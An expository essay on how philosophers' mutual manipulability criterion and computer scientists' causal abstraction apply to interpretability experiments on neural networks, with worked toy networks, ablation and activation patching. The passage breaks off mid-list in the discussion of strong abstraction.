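# Causal abstraction and mutual manipulability as tests of how a neural network works

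## Mechanisms, their parts and the mutual manipulability criterion

Mutual manipulability and causal abstraction are two tests of claims about how a system works internally. Philosophers of science use mutual manipulability to decide which parts of a system, such as a brain or a cell, belong in the explanation of something it does. A part belongs if changing the part changes the behaviour and changing the behaviour changes the part. Causal abstraction comes from computer science and tests whether a system carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers apply it mostly to artificial neural networks, such as language models and image classifiers. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how these networks turn inputs into outputs, relies on experiments of both kinds.

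### Mechanisms and components

The new mechanists, the late twentieth-century philosophers who gave "mechanism" its present technical sense, worked from case studies in biology. Biologists usually explain something by describing what its parts do and how they fit together, and seldom by deriving it from laws. After a decade of competing definitions, most new mechanists settled on a minimal one. *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a mechanism for a phenomenon as parts whose activities and interactions are organised so as to be responsible for that phenomenon.

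The phenomenon is the behaviour that the mechanism explains. A common example is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs up when something touches its head. Touch receptors turn the touch into an electrical signal, a sensory neuron labelled ALML helps to pass the signal on, and motor neurons and muscles then drive the worm backwards. *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) argues that the worm has a mechanism for backing up and others for the other things it does, but no mechanism of the worm as a whole. Without the activity, the components count as parts only because we can imagine the mechanism working, as with the wheels of a stopped clock.

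Not everything inside the worm belongs to the mechanism for backing up. Couch's *Mechanisms and Constitutive Relevance* gives the example of the eye, where the light-sensitive cells of the retina contribute to colour discrimination but floating waste products do not, even though both are spatially parts of the eye. Craver calls the waste products mere parts and the retinal cells components. Whether a part is a component depends on the phenomenon. The lens matters a great deal to focusing, but Couch argues that one can understand how the eye acquires information from light without it. Constitutive relevance is the relation between a phenomenon and a part whose activity belongs to the mechanism for that phenomenon.

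A constitutive explanation describes what a phenomenon consists in, whereas an ordinary causal explanation cites an earlier cause. For example, we can explain a balloon's swelling causally by saying that someone heated it, or constitutively by saying that the molecules inside move faster and strike the rubber harder.

Carl Craver's book *Explaining the Brain* (2007) sets a demanding norm for explanations of this second type. *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) quotes it as requiring a good explanation to describe "all and only" the relevant components, together with their activities, properties and organisation. Both "all" and "only" matter partly for practical reasons, because people want mechanistic explanations partly in order to control things. If an explanation omits a component, its users can't see one of the ways the behaviour could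 break, and if it includes an irrelevant part, they will adjust something that makes no difference. Scientists aren't expected to produce the full list, but the norm is a standard for judging how close an explanation comes to this ideal, and how close it needs to come depends on its purpose.

### Craver's criterion

The norm is useless without a way to tell components from bystanders, and Craver's 2007 criterion, mutual manipulability, is meant to supply one. It has two halves. To establish that a part is relevant, it is enough to show that one can change the behaviour of the whole by intervening on the part, and that one can change the part by intervening on the behaviour of the whole. To establish that a part is irrelevant, it is enough to show that one can do neither. Craver and colleagues put this in symbols. Let B stand for "manipulating the part changes the phenomenon" (bottom-up),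 T for "manipulating the phenomenon changes the part" (top-down), and R for "the part is constitutively relevant". Then:

- if B and T, then R;
- if not B and not T, then not R.

These do not form an "if and only if" statement, because the criterion is inconclusive when only one of B and T holds.

In a bottom-up experiment on the worm, a researcher might destroy the ALML neuron and check whether the worm still backs away from a tap, or inject current into the neuron and check whether the worm backs up without a tap. In a top-down experiment, the researcher would tap the worm's head and record from the neuron while the worm reverses. Craver adds that the interventions should be "ideal" in the philosopher James Woodward's sense, meaning that the experimenter changes one thing and affects the other only through that change. Critics reply that nobody can intervene on a whole in this way, because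 its behaviour cannot change unless some of its parts change too.

Craver's example of a bystander is blood flow in the brain. Blood flow changes when a person performs a cognitive task, which is what functional brain imaging depends on, so the top-down test comes out positive. But if an experimenter prevents the increase in blood flow, the person can still do the task. Craver concludes that blood flow is not a component of the mechanism. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, a 2026 paper, draws a matching contrast between activation measures, which indicate which brain regions are engaged during a task, and damage from strokes, which indicates which regions the task requires.

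Blood flow passes the top-down test but fails the bottom-up one, so the criterion leaves its status undecided, yet Craver rules it out. Baumgartner and Casini take passages like this one as evidence that Craver uses mutual manipulability as a necessary condition as well as a sufficient one. Craver and colleagues reply that the 2007 text repeatedly describes it as sufficient and even offers counterexamples to the claim that it is necessary. Whoever is right about the text, excluding blood flow requires the extra rule that failing the bottom-up test is enough to exclude a part. That rule is attractive, but it gives the wrong answer when a second part can take over from the first.

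### Running the test on a neural network

A neural network consists of many simple calculating elements, called units or, by analogy with the brain, neurons, arranged in layers. Each unit takes the numbers produced by the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and usually applies a simple function to the total, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The resulting number is the unit's activation. An automatic training procedure sets the weights, so the programmers do not choose what any unit does.

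*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small network of this sort as three equations:

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

Here X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are the activations of two hidden layers, and Y is the output. Once the input is fixed, nothing in the network is random. An intervention replaces one of the equations, or one coordinate of it, and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, a researcher can set a single unit in H₂ to zero and compute the resulting Y.

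As Chris Olah's note *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* points out, researchers can record the response of every unit in an artificial network to as many inputs as they like, whereas neuroscientists can record from only a limited number of neurons and show an animal only a limited number of stimuli. Researchers can also set any internal value in the network to any number.

Several philosophers have concluded that the new mechanists' framework applies to neural networks. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, recommend studying complex trained networks the way biologists study organisms. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, counts neurons, layers and circuits as the parts, and treats operations such as activation as what those parts do. Rabiza assumes, without much argument, that units qualify as parts because they are abstractions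 from the underlying hardware. The phenomenon to be explained is usually the network's mapping from inputs to outputs on some task, such as completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".

The bottom-up half of Craver's criterion corresponds to two standard techniques. Ablation replaces a component's activation with zero or with its average over a dataset. Activation patching replaces it with the activation from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate patching with two prompts. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and inserts the saved value at one chosen place. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the activation at that place affects which landmark the model answers about. Ablation is less specific, because the activations in the Colosseum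 run also carry the information that the sentence is English and that it states a fact about a location, and ablating a component may disturb any of this. A patch disturbs only what differs between the two prompts. Researchers working on causal abstraction call such patches interchange interventions.

To test the top-down half of the criterion, the researcher changes the network's input and records what the component does. Changing the input corresponds to tapping the worm on the head.

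A made-up network small enough to check by hand illustrates how the criterion applies. It computes the total for an order of three items at prices *x*, *y* and *z*, plus a delivery charge of 5. It has five hidden units, and its output is the sum of the first three, A, B and C. For prices of 2, 3 and 4, A holds 5, B holds 4 and C holds 5, so the total is 14.

| Unit | What it holds | Does setting it change the output? | Does changing the prices change it? | Verdict |
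|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | *x* + *y* | yes | yes | relevant |
| B | *z* | yes | yes | relevant |
| C | always 5 | yes | no | undecided |
| D | *x*, but the output ignores it | no | yes | undecided |
| E | always 0, and the output ignores it | no | no | irrelevant |

Unit D, like blood flow, tracks the task but contributes nothing to the output. Unit C is the delivery charge, and most people would want it in the explanation of how the network arrives at 14. The mutual manipulability criterion doesn't settle whether either unit is part of the mechanism.

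In a trained network, the bottom-up result also depends on how the researcher intervenes. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions of patching. Inserting a value from a bad run into a good one tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour. Inserting a value from a good run into a bad one tests whether it is sufficient. Suppose two components feed a third that needs only one of them. Spoiling either one alone changes nothing because the other is enough, but rescuing either one restores the behaviour. If the third component needs both, spoiling either one breaks the behaviour and rescuing only one doesn't restore it. Trained language models contain such backups. Certain attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) start doing a task when a researcher disables the heads that normally do it. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the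 backup made up about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so disabling the original head still had a measurable effect, but the head looked much less important than it was. A null result from ablation is therefore weak evidence that a part is irrelevant.

Some experiments test both halves of the criterion in sequence. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) describes how AlKhamissi and colleagues adapted a method that neuroscientists use to find language areas in the brain, and used it to pick out the units in language models that responded selectively to language. When they ablated those units, the models got significantly worse at linguistic tasks. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports a similar experiment on 20 language models, with units that respond to theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want.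 It compared ablating these units with ablating the least active ones, and found that the theory-of-mind units were also causally involved in pragmatic tasks, where a reader has to grasp what a speaker means beyond the literal words.

In a sense, that satisfies mutual manipulability. But *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) suggests that the method behind the language result may simply have found outlier units. Setting outliers to zero can damage a model in ways that have little to do with language. Such units would still pass the test in both directions, because they respond to the task and performance on it drops without them.

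### Relevance and role

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish a component's causal relevance (whether changing it affects the behaviour) from its causal role (what it does). The same intervention effect can fit several accounts of that role. In zebra finches, for example, briefly silencing a certain song region immediately stops the bird from singing properly, but if the region is permanently destroyed, the song eventually recovers. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the sudden silencing, which disrupts circuits further downstream. The immediate failure therefore shows that the region is connected to singing, but not what it contributes.

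The same gap appears in the made-up network. Suppose a second network gives the same total for every order, but its unit A holds only *y*, its unit B holds *x* + *z*, and its unit C still holds the delivery charge. Unit A again passes in both directions, since setting it to zero lowers the total and changing *y* changes the unit. It therefore meets the criterion in both networks, although it holds a subtotal in the first and a single price in the second. For prices of 2, 3 and 4, setting A to zero lowers the total by five in the first network and by three in the second. But mutual manipulability requires only that something changes, and the size of the drop becomes informative once someone has proposed what the unit holds and worked out how large the drop should be. Craver designed the criterion to decide which parts belong to a mechanism. Interpretability researchers usually want to know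 more than that, so they have to ask whether passing the test shows what a part computes.

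## Objections to mutual manipulability and the criteria proposed to replace it

To apply Craver's criterion, an experimenter must change the behaviour of a whole and see whether a part changes as a result. Several philosophers have argued that this is impossible, at least in Craver's sense of "change". Craver has since revised the criterion, and some of the critics have proposed a different one.

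### Why nobody can intervene on a whole

Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (2016), derive the impossibility from three premises that most mechanists accept:

- An ideal intervention, in Woodward's sense, is surgical: if it changes X in order to test X's influence on Y, it may affect Y only by way of X.
- A phenomenon cannot change unless the behaviour of at least one of its parts changes too. Philosophers call this supervenience.
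- Parts and wholes do not cause one another. Causes come before their effects and are separate from them, whereas a part's activity takes place within the activity of the whole.

Suppose someone intervenes on a phenomenon. By the second premise, at least one of its parts also changes, so the intervention is a cause of both changes. It could change the phenomenon, which then changes the part, or change the part, which then changes the phenomenon, or cause the two changes separately. The third premise excludes the first two, because in both a part and a whole are cause and effect. But if the intervention causes the changes separately, it reaches the part by a route that bypasses the phenomenon, so it isn't surgical.

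Baumgartner and Gebharter illustrate this with the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. As it folds, certain cells release potassium ions and lose internal pressure, and their tissue collapses. Suppose a botanist touches the plant and records the release of potassium. The touch is a common cause of the folding and the release, as is anything else that makes the plant fold. The experiment only looks top-down, because the touch does not cause the release by making the plant fold.

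How serious this objection is for Craver depends on the long-disputed question of whether mutual manipulability is necessary for constitutive relevance. If it is necessary, then no part is constitutively relevant to anything, because no experiment ever satisfies the criterion. If it is only sufficient, the criterion doesn't rule out any part, but it can never show that a part is relevant.

One could escape the problem by giving up a premise. Bert Leuridan drops the third and treats constitution as causation running in both directions, but then every whole forms instantaneous causal loops with its own parts, which few mechanists want. Woodward has relaxed the first, so that an intervention on a whole may also change the parts on which it supervenes. Touching the mimosa then counts as such an intervention. But Baumgartner and Gebharter show that wholes and parts that pass the relaxed test also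 count as causes of one another, which contradicts the third premise. They repair this by requiring that a cause can change strictly before its effect does.

The repaired theory is consistent, but it leaves top-down experiments unable to show whether a part helps to constitute the whole or merely shares causes with it. If every such experiment acts on the whole and the part separately, we should expect the two to change together in either case.

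### Matched interlevel experiments

Craver and colleagues agree that parts and wholes cannot cause each other. They think the objection doesn't even need supervenience, because overlap is enough. They quote the philosopher David Lewis, who pointed out that speaking a whole sentence does not cause one to speak its first half. Their reply is that top-down experiments never were interventions on wholes. An experimenter who taps the worm's head sets the conditions under which the phenomenon starts. The tap is the input, the backward movement is the output, and the phenomenon is the process that leads from one to the other. The ALML neuron fires somewhere in between:

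tap → … → ALML fires → … → worm reverses

This is an ordinary causal chain, and the tap doesn't overlap with the neuron's firing. Craver and colleagues then identify constitutive relevance with causal betweenness. A part is relevant if the input contributes to its activity and its activity contributes to the output. They treat experiments only as evidence for this relation. Their new criterion, matched interlevel experiments, lists four conditions that are jointly enough to establish it:

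- Inhibition: the experimenter produces the input while preventing the part's activity, and the output changes or fails to appear.
- Stimulation: the experimenter stimulates the part, and the output appears.
- Detection: the experimenter produces the input, observes the output, and finds that the part is active too.
- Matching: the activity in the inhibition and stimulation experiments is of the same kind as the activity in the detection experiment, and the two fall within overlapping ranges.

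The matching condition exists because a word like "activation" can cover very different things. Suppose the neuron fires in oscillating bursts when a hair touches the worm's head, but an experimenter drives it with a steady train of 80 spikes per second, and the worm turns. That doesn't show what the bursts do. The mismatch can also be in degree. Brushing the worm's head makes the neuron fire faster, and extreme stimulation can make it fire so fast that it dies. Without the matching condition, one might conclude that the firing rate lies causally between brushing and cell death, although brushing the worm can't kill the neuron. Craver and colleagues admit that the condition is vague, and they have no general account of when two activities are of the same kind or what counts as overlap.

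They also say that a part can be relevant without meeting all four conditions. Humans have two kidneys, and either one alone can regulate the concentration of blood plasma. If a surgeon removes one, the other compensates, so an inhibition experiment shows no effect unless it puts the system under heavy strain. Yet both kidneys belong to the mechanism. The backup attention heads in language models raise the same problem.

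The other example is the bottom bracket of a bicycle, which holds the spindle that joins the two pedal cranks. Without it, pedalling doesn't move the bicycle. But nobody can drive the bicycle by stimulating the bracket, and pedalling doesn't change the bracket, which does its job by staying as it is. Craver and colleagues think every mechanism depends on standing conditions like this one. The delivery charge in the made-up network is also a standing condition.

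### Three readings of "causally between"

Baumgartner and Casini (2025) argue that this reply gives up most of what Craver originally wanted. Tapping the worm changes the input, not the phenomenon. If the phenomenon is the relation between taps and reversals, changing it means changing which response follows which tap, for instance by rewiring the worm's brain. The test is therefore no longer mutual. The input affects the part, the part affects the output, and constitutive explanation becomes a kind of causal explanation. Craver and colleagues would probably accept much of this, since they call constitutive relevance a kind of causal mediation. The objection counts against them only if constitution has to be something other than causation.

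The objection that "causally between" is ambiguous is harder to answer. Baumgartner and Casini find three readings of the phrase and argue that none fits the new criterion.

On the path reading, a part counts as a component if it lies on a causal path from the input to the output. Two of the experiments are enough to establish this. Detection shows that the input affects the part, and either inhibition or stimulation shows that the part affects the output. The other bottom-up experiment and the matching condition are therefore redundant.

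The process reading is more demanding because it requires some value of the input to produce an activity in the part, and that same activity to produce the output. For example, the drug finasteride lowers testosterone, and testosterone below a certain threshold causes hair growth, so there is a causal path from the drug to hair growth. But if the drug can't push testosterone below the threshold, no dose will make hair grow. Matching looks like an attempt to exclude such cases.

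Baumgartner and Casini then construct a case that it fails to exclude. A system has an input, an output, two parts in between (call them P and Q) and a background condition with three possible settings. Everything except the background is either on or off. Q always copies the input. The rest depends on the background:

| Background | When P is on | When the output is on | Experiment that succeeds |
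|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always | when P and Q are both on | inhibition: with the input on, switching P off switches the output off |
| 2 | never, unless someone intervenes | when P is on | stimulation: switching P on switches the output on |
| 3 | when the input is on | when Q is on | detection: switching the input on switches on both P and the output |

P passes all three experiments, and its values match across them. Yet the input never influences the output through P. In backgrounds 1 and 2 the input has no effect on P, and in background 3 P has no effect on the output. A standard test from causal modelling correctly shows that the influence runs through Q. If the experimenter holds Q fixed and varies the input, the output stays the same in every background. If the experimenter holds P fixed, the input can still change the output in background 3.

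The example works only because each experiment takes place against a different background, and P fails within any single background. Craver's 2007 criterion required both manipulations to work in the conditions relevant to the request for explanation, but the four new conditions contain no such clause. Restoring it would block the counterexample, so the problem seems to lie more in the wording of the conditions than in the idea of causal betweenness. The clause may be hard to apply in practice, though, because a biologist who combines a lesion study on some animals with recordings from others may not know whether the background was the same.

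Under the modulation reading, which is meant to include the bicycle bracket, a part counts as a component if it lies on the path from input to output or affects how that path works. But pedalling has no effect on the bracket, so it is odd to say that the bracket lies causally between pedalling and moving. And if standing conditions count, then so do gravity, oxygen and moderate temperatures, and nearly every phenomenon on earth has the same long list of components. Craver and colleagues can't easily adopt the obvious remedy of admitting only standing conditions that are parts of the bicycle, because they removed the acting whole from their definition to escape the original objection.

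The new criterion also gives no way to show that a part is irrelevant. Under mutual manipulability, a part that failed in both directions was excluded. Failing the new test proves nothing, because relevant parts such as kidneys and brackets fail it too. A neuroscientist can't use it to exclude even blood flow, Craver's own example of a bystander. Baumgartner and Casini point to the debate over whether objects outside the body can be part of someone's thinking, in which one philosopher has used the new test to argue that a wearable holographic device is part of the process by which its user predicts the structure of proteins. They observe that the test can support such a claim but never count against it. Craver and colleagues mention other sources of evidence, such as timing and anatomy, and any case for excluding a part would have to rest on those.

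Kistler, in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, worries instead that causal betweenness leaves no room for levels. A neuron in the worm's chain is itself a mechanism whose parts include ion channels. One can replace the neuron with the chain of its parts, then each part with the chain of its own parts, and so on, until a single chain of the most basic activities remains. Craver and colleagues say that the whole process is at a higher level than its steps, but Kistler replies that the whole process isn't a variable in their causal model.

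### The No De-Coupling theory

Baumgartner and Casini's own theory starts from the original objection and turns it into a definition. If nobody can change a phenomenon without also changing its components, perhaps that is what makes them its components. On the No De-Coupling theory, a part is constitutively relevant to a phenomenon if and only if it belongs to some set of variables that meets four conditions:

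- Parthood: what the members of the set do is a part of the phenomenon in space and time.
- Coupling: every cause of the phenomenon among the variables under study is also a cause of a change in at least one member of the set.
- Minimality: no member is superfluous. If one drops any of them, the remaining members are no longer coupled to the phenomenon in this way.
- No De-Coupling: the coupling survives however many further variables researchers add to the study.

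Baumgartner and Casini's *An Abductive Theory of Constitution* (2017) uses a moving car to explain why a set of constituents must be minimal. A crash can stop the car and warp its ashtray, and starting the engine starts both the journey and the air conditioning, so the ashtray and the air conditioning share causes with the car's movement. But if they are removed from the set, every cause of the movement still changes the engine, the transmission or the wheels. The theory therefore excludes them as superfluous.

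The theory can therefore rule parts out again. Both kidneys are also components under it, though perhaps in different minimal sets. The bicycle bracket is not a component, assuming it is a standing condition and shares no causes with the bicycle's movement. Craver and colleagues, however, consider the bracket clearly part of the drive train, so it is a component under their theory.

The theory is hard to use because its last condition is a claim about every cause of the phenomenon, including undiscovered ones, and no finite series of experiments can establish it. Baumgartner and Casini acknowledge this and contrast constitution with causation. To show that X causes Y, an experimenter can in principle hold everything else fixed, change X and watch Y. No experiment could do the same for constitution, because its results would also fit a model in which the whole and the parts merely have common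 causes. Researchers instead infer constitution as the best explanation of their repeated failure to find a cause that affects the whole without affecting the parts, and the next experiment might overturn that inference. Excluding a part is also provisional, because a cause that separates the phenomenon from one set of parts doesn't show that a given member of that set belongs to no other set that constitutes the phenomenon.

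Some philosophers don't see this as a defect. Şerban and Holm, in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, argue that the theory describes neuroscience better than mutual manipulability does. Their example is research on memory and long-term potentiation, a cellular process that may underlie how the brain stores information.

In 2020 Baumgartner, Casini and Beate Krickel proposed a condition that a single suitable intervention was meant to satisfy. The intervention must change the part and the whole at the same time, and it may directly cause at most one behaviour at each lower level. Kistler objects that only the first step in a chain could meet this condition, because the intervention reaches all the later steps indirectly. Often even the first step would fail, as when a harsh touch excites several of the worm's sensory neurons in parallel.

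### What carries over to neural networks

The 2016 objection has little force against experiments on neural networks, where the phenomenon is already defined as an input-output relation. A researcher who changes the prompt intervenes on the input, and the activations change as ordinary effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mechanism, on the process view, as the items that mediate between inputs and outputs, as a network's hidden units do. Baumgartner and Casini's distinction also applies, because a new prompt changes the input, while changing the phenomenon would require changing the network's weights.

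All three experiments are easy to run on a network. Ablation inhibits a component, setting its activation by hand stimulates it, and recording its activation detects it. In practice, matching means inserting values close to those the component normally takes. If a unit's activation never comes near zero on ordinary text, setting it to zero breaks this rule, and the resulting damage is poor evidence of what the unit normally does. Researchers who ablate outlier units and conclude that they have found the units for language may be making this mistake. Activation patching follows the rule more closely because it inserts a value that the unit took on another input.

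The case of P and Q shows why combining results from different prompts is risky. The weights stay fixed during these experiments, but the rest of the prompt can act as a background condition. A component might pass the ablation test on one set of prompts, the stimulation test on another and the recording test on a third, without ever carrying information from input to output. Researchers can guard against this by running all three tests on the same prompts. Keeping conditions the same across tests is much easier with a network than with a worm.

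The new criterion changes the result for one unit in the made-up network. Unit E was irrelevant under mutual manipulability and is now undecided, although it is clear from the weights that it does nothing. Unit A still passes in both versions of the network, because in each it lies causally between the prices and the total. The matching condition compares the values a unit takes in different experiments but does not test what those values stand for.

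## What causal abstraction requires

Causal abstraction tests a specific proposal about what each unit holds, such as that unit A in the made-up network holds a subtotal rather than a single price. Mutual manipulability and matched interlevel experiments cannot distinguish those two possibilities. The researcher writes down an algorithm the network might be carrying out and specifies which units correspond to which steps. The network passes if interventions on those units have the effects the algorithm predicts.

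### Causal models and hard interventions

Both the algorithm and the network have to be written as causal models. A deterministic causal model consists of a set of variables, the possible values of each variable, and a function for each variable, called its mechanism, that computes its value from those of other variables. If no variable depends on itself, even indirectly, the mechanisms determine exactly one value for each variable. Running the model means computing these values, starting with the inputs and working forward.

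A hard intervention replaces the mechanism of one or more variables with a constant and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. Ablating a unit is a hard intervention, and so is giving the model an input, because it fixes the input variables.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) illustrate this with a task that psychologists give to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have not succeeded.

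In the simplest version each object is a 0 or a 1. The inputs are A1 and A2 (the first pair) and A3 and A4 (the second pair), and an obvious algorithm has three steps:

- B1 = 1 if A1 equals A2, otherwise 0
- B2 = 1 if A3 equals A4, otherwise 0
- C = 1 if B1 equals B2, otherwise 0

This is the high-level model. On the input 1, 0, 1, 1 it gives B1 = 0, B2 = 1 and C = 0. If someone intervenes to set B2 to 0, B2 stays at 0 even though A3 and A4 are equal, and C becomes 1.

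### A network that compares pairs

The low-level model is a small neural network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand for the same task. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit applies ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Numbering the hidden units from 1 to 8, the first layer computes:

- unit 1 = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and unit 2 = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
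- unit 3 = ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and unit 4 = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

If the first two inputs are equal, units 1 and 2 are both 0. If they differ, one of the two units is 1 and the other is 0. The sum of units 1 and 2 is therefore the absolute difference within the first pair, which we can call d₁. Likewise, units 3 and 4 add up to d₂, the difference within the second pair. The second layer and the output then compute:

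- unit 5 = ReLU(d₁ − d₂) and unit 6 = ReLU(d₂ − d₁)
- unit 7 = d₁ and unit 8 = d₂
- Y = ReLU(unit 5 + unit 6 − 0.99 × unit 7 − 0.99 × unit 8)

Units 5 and 6 add up to |d₁ − d₂|, so the output is Y = ReLU(|d₁ − d₂| − 0.99(d₁ + d₂)). An output of 0 means "same relation", and a positive output means "different relation".

| First pair | Second pair | d₁ | d₂ | Before the last ReLU | Y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
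| equal | equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | same |
| unequal | equal | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | different |
| equal | unequal | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | different |
| unequal | unequal | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | same |

Both 0.99 weights must be negative. At least one copy of the paper shows them as +0.99, but Y would then be 1.98 for two unequal pairs, and the network would wrongly output "different".

So the network gives the right answers. That doesn't show that it gets them in the way the algorithm does, because many other procedures would fill in the last column of the table identically. To claim that it follows the algorithm, one has to say where in the network B1 and B2 are. This is the job of an alignment, which assigns network components to each high-level variable and gives a rule for translating their values:

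| High-level variable | Network components | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3, A4 | x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ respectively | same value |
| B1 | units 1 and 2 | 1 if the two units are equal, otherwise 0 |
| B2 | units 3 and 4 | 1 if the two units are equal, otherwise 0 |
| C | Y | 1 if Y is 0, otherwise 0 |
| none | units 5, 6, 7 and 8 | ignored |

### Exact transformation

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, asked when two causal models with different amounts of detail can both describe the same system. They began with a case where this fails. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and diet experiments gave contradictory results. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it. Raising total cholesterol therefore has no single effect on the heart for a model to predict,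 because a diet can raise the total by raising either one.

An exact transformation excludes such cases. It uses two translations, which the literature writes with Greek letters. The function τ (tau) turns a full set of low-level values into a full set of high-level values, as the alignment table does. The function ω (omega) turns low-level interventions into high-level interventions. Write Run(L, i) for the values of all the variables when the low-level model L runs under the intervention i. The high-level model H is an exact transformation of L if, for every low-level intervention i that has a translation,

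τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

On the left-hand side, the experimenter intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the outcome. On the right-hand side, the experimenter translates the intervention, applies it to the algorithm and runs the algorithm. Both sides must give the same values for the intermediate variables as well as the output. Rubenstein and colleagues wrote their equation for models with random inputs, so each side is a probability distribution. The deterministic version is enough for the networks discussed here.

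We can check one intervention by hand. When the input is 0, 0, 1, 1, both pairs are equal, units 1 to 4 are all 0, Y is 0, and the answer is "same". We then set unit 1 to 1 and unit 2 to 0, the values they would have if the first pair were 1, 0. This gives d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 0, so units 5 to 8 are 1, 0, 1 and 0, and Y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. Under the alignment, this outcome corresponds to B1 = 0, B2 = 1 and C = 0.

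The other route translates the intervention first. The intervention makes units 1 and 2 unequal, which corresponds to setting B1 to 0. The algorithm then runs on the input 0, 0, 1, 1 with B1 fixed at 0. It computes B2 = 1 and, because B1 and B2 differ, gives C = 0, the same result as the first route.

This does not need to be repeated for every input, because the first layer affects the output only through d₁ and d₂. The four rows of the earlier table therefore cover every combination of B1 and B2, whether the inputs or an experimenter produced it. In each row, the network's answer matches the one the algorithm computes from B1 and B2. A computer can check larger cases. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of the network with 24 hidden units that compares triangles, squares and pentagons. Its alignment covers more than half a million interventions,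 and running the paper's code confirms that the equation holds.

The equation can fail even for a unit that carries exactly the right information. Unit 7 always equals d₁, so its value shows whether the first pair is equal. Suppose we align B1 with unit 7 instead of units 1 and 2. On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, unit 7 is 1 and the answer is "different". Setting unit 7 to 0 should make the network behave as if the first pair were equal, in which case the algorithm predicts "same". But units 5 and 6 still reflect the real difference, so Y rises from 0.01 to 1 and the answer remains "different". When we flip unit 7 in each of the table's four rows, the network gives the predicted answer in only one.

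Rubenstein and colleagues also place two conditions on ω. Every high-level intervention must have at least one low-level counterpart, since otherwise the high-level model would describe experiments that nobody could carry out. And ω must preserve order: if one low-level intervention merely adds to another, the same must hold for their translations. Suppose the high-level model contains only the sum of two low-level variables, X₁ and X₂, and that X₁ is always 1 unless someone intervenes. Setting X₂ to 0 makes the sum 1, and then setting X₁ to 0 as well makes the sum 0. The second step only adds to the first at the low level, but the first step translates as "set the sum to 1" and the two steps together as "set the sum to 0", which contradict each other. The two models' outcomes match in both cases, but an experimenter who reasoned with the high-level model would conclude that the second step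 required undoing the first.

### Ruling out matches that are too easy

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, showed that the definition of exact transformation is too permissive, because even unrelated models can satisfy it. Suppose each of two models has a single input that it receives with certainty, and the only intervention allowed is doing nothing. If τ translates every state of one model into the state the other reaches, the equation holds. This works in both directions, so each model is an exact transformation of the other.

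Their first remedy is to require a match for every probability distribution over the low-level inputs, so that a researcher can no longer get a match by choosing a convenient distribution. They call the result a uniform transformation, and prove that this requirement amounts to requiring a fixed translation of inputs under which the equation holds for each input separately.

A uniform transformation still leaves the researcher free to choose ω, and this freedom can hide a difference in causal structure. In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, two models each have the variables X₁ and X₂. In one model X₂ copies X₁, and in the other the two are independent. The copying model allows only interventions that set X₁, while the independent model allows only interventions that set both variables to the same value. If ω maps "set X₁ to 1" to "set both to 1", the outcomes always match, and each model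 is a uniform transformation of the other. Yet X₁ affects X₂ only in the copying model, and a causal model is supposed to represent such effects.

In another example, the high-level model has an extra variable that acts as a switch. The model behaves exactly like the low-level one when the switch is on and arbitrarily when it is off. No low-level state corresponds to "off", so the equation never tests that case. The high-level model is supposed to be simpler, but it has added behaviour that has no basis in the system it describes.

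Beckers and Halpern's next notion, τ-abstraction, excludes both examples. It requires τ to reach every high-level state, which removes the switch, and τ determines ω, so the researcher can't choose ω separately. To translate a low-level intervention, we apply τ to every low-level state in which the chosen variables have the chosen values. If the result is exactly the set of high-level states in which certain variables have certain values, the intervention translates as setting those variables to those values. Otherwise it has no translation. In the pair-equality network, τ maps the states in which units 1 and 2 are 1 and 0 to the set of all high-level states in which B1 is 0, so setting the units to those values translates as setting B1 to 0.

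A τ-abstraction can still hold for a hand-picked set of interventions. Strong abstraction removes that choice as well. It requires the equation to hold for every low-level intervention that has a translation, and it requires these translations to include every possible high-level intervention. Beckers and Halpern give two sensible abstractions that are not strong:

- A low-level model contains an object's mass, velocity and height, and a high-level model contains its kinetic and potential energy. Setting the mass alone leaves every combination of energies possible, because velocity and height could still be anything. By the rule above, it therefore translates as "do nothing". But changing the mass of a moving object does change its energy, so the equation fails.
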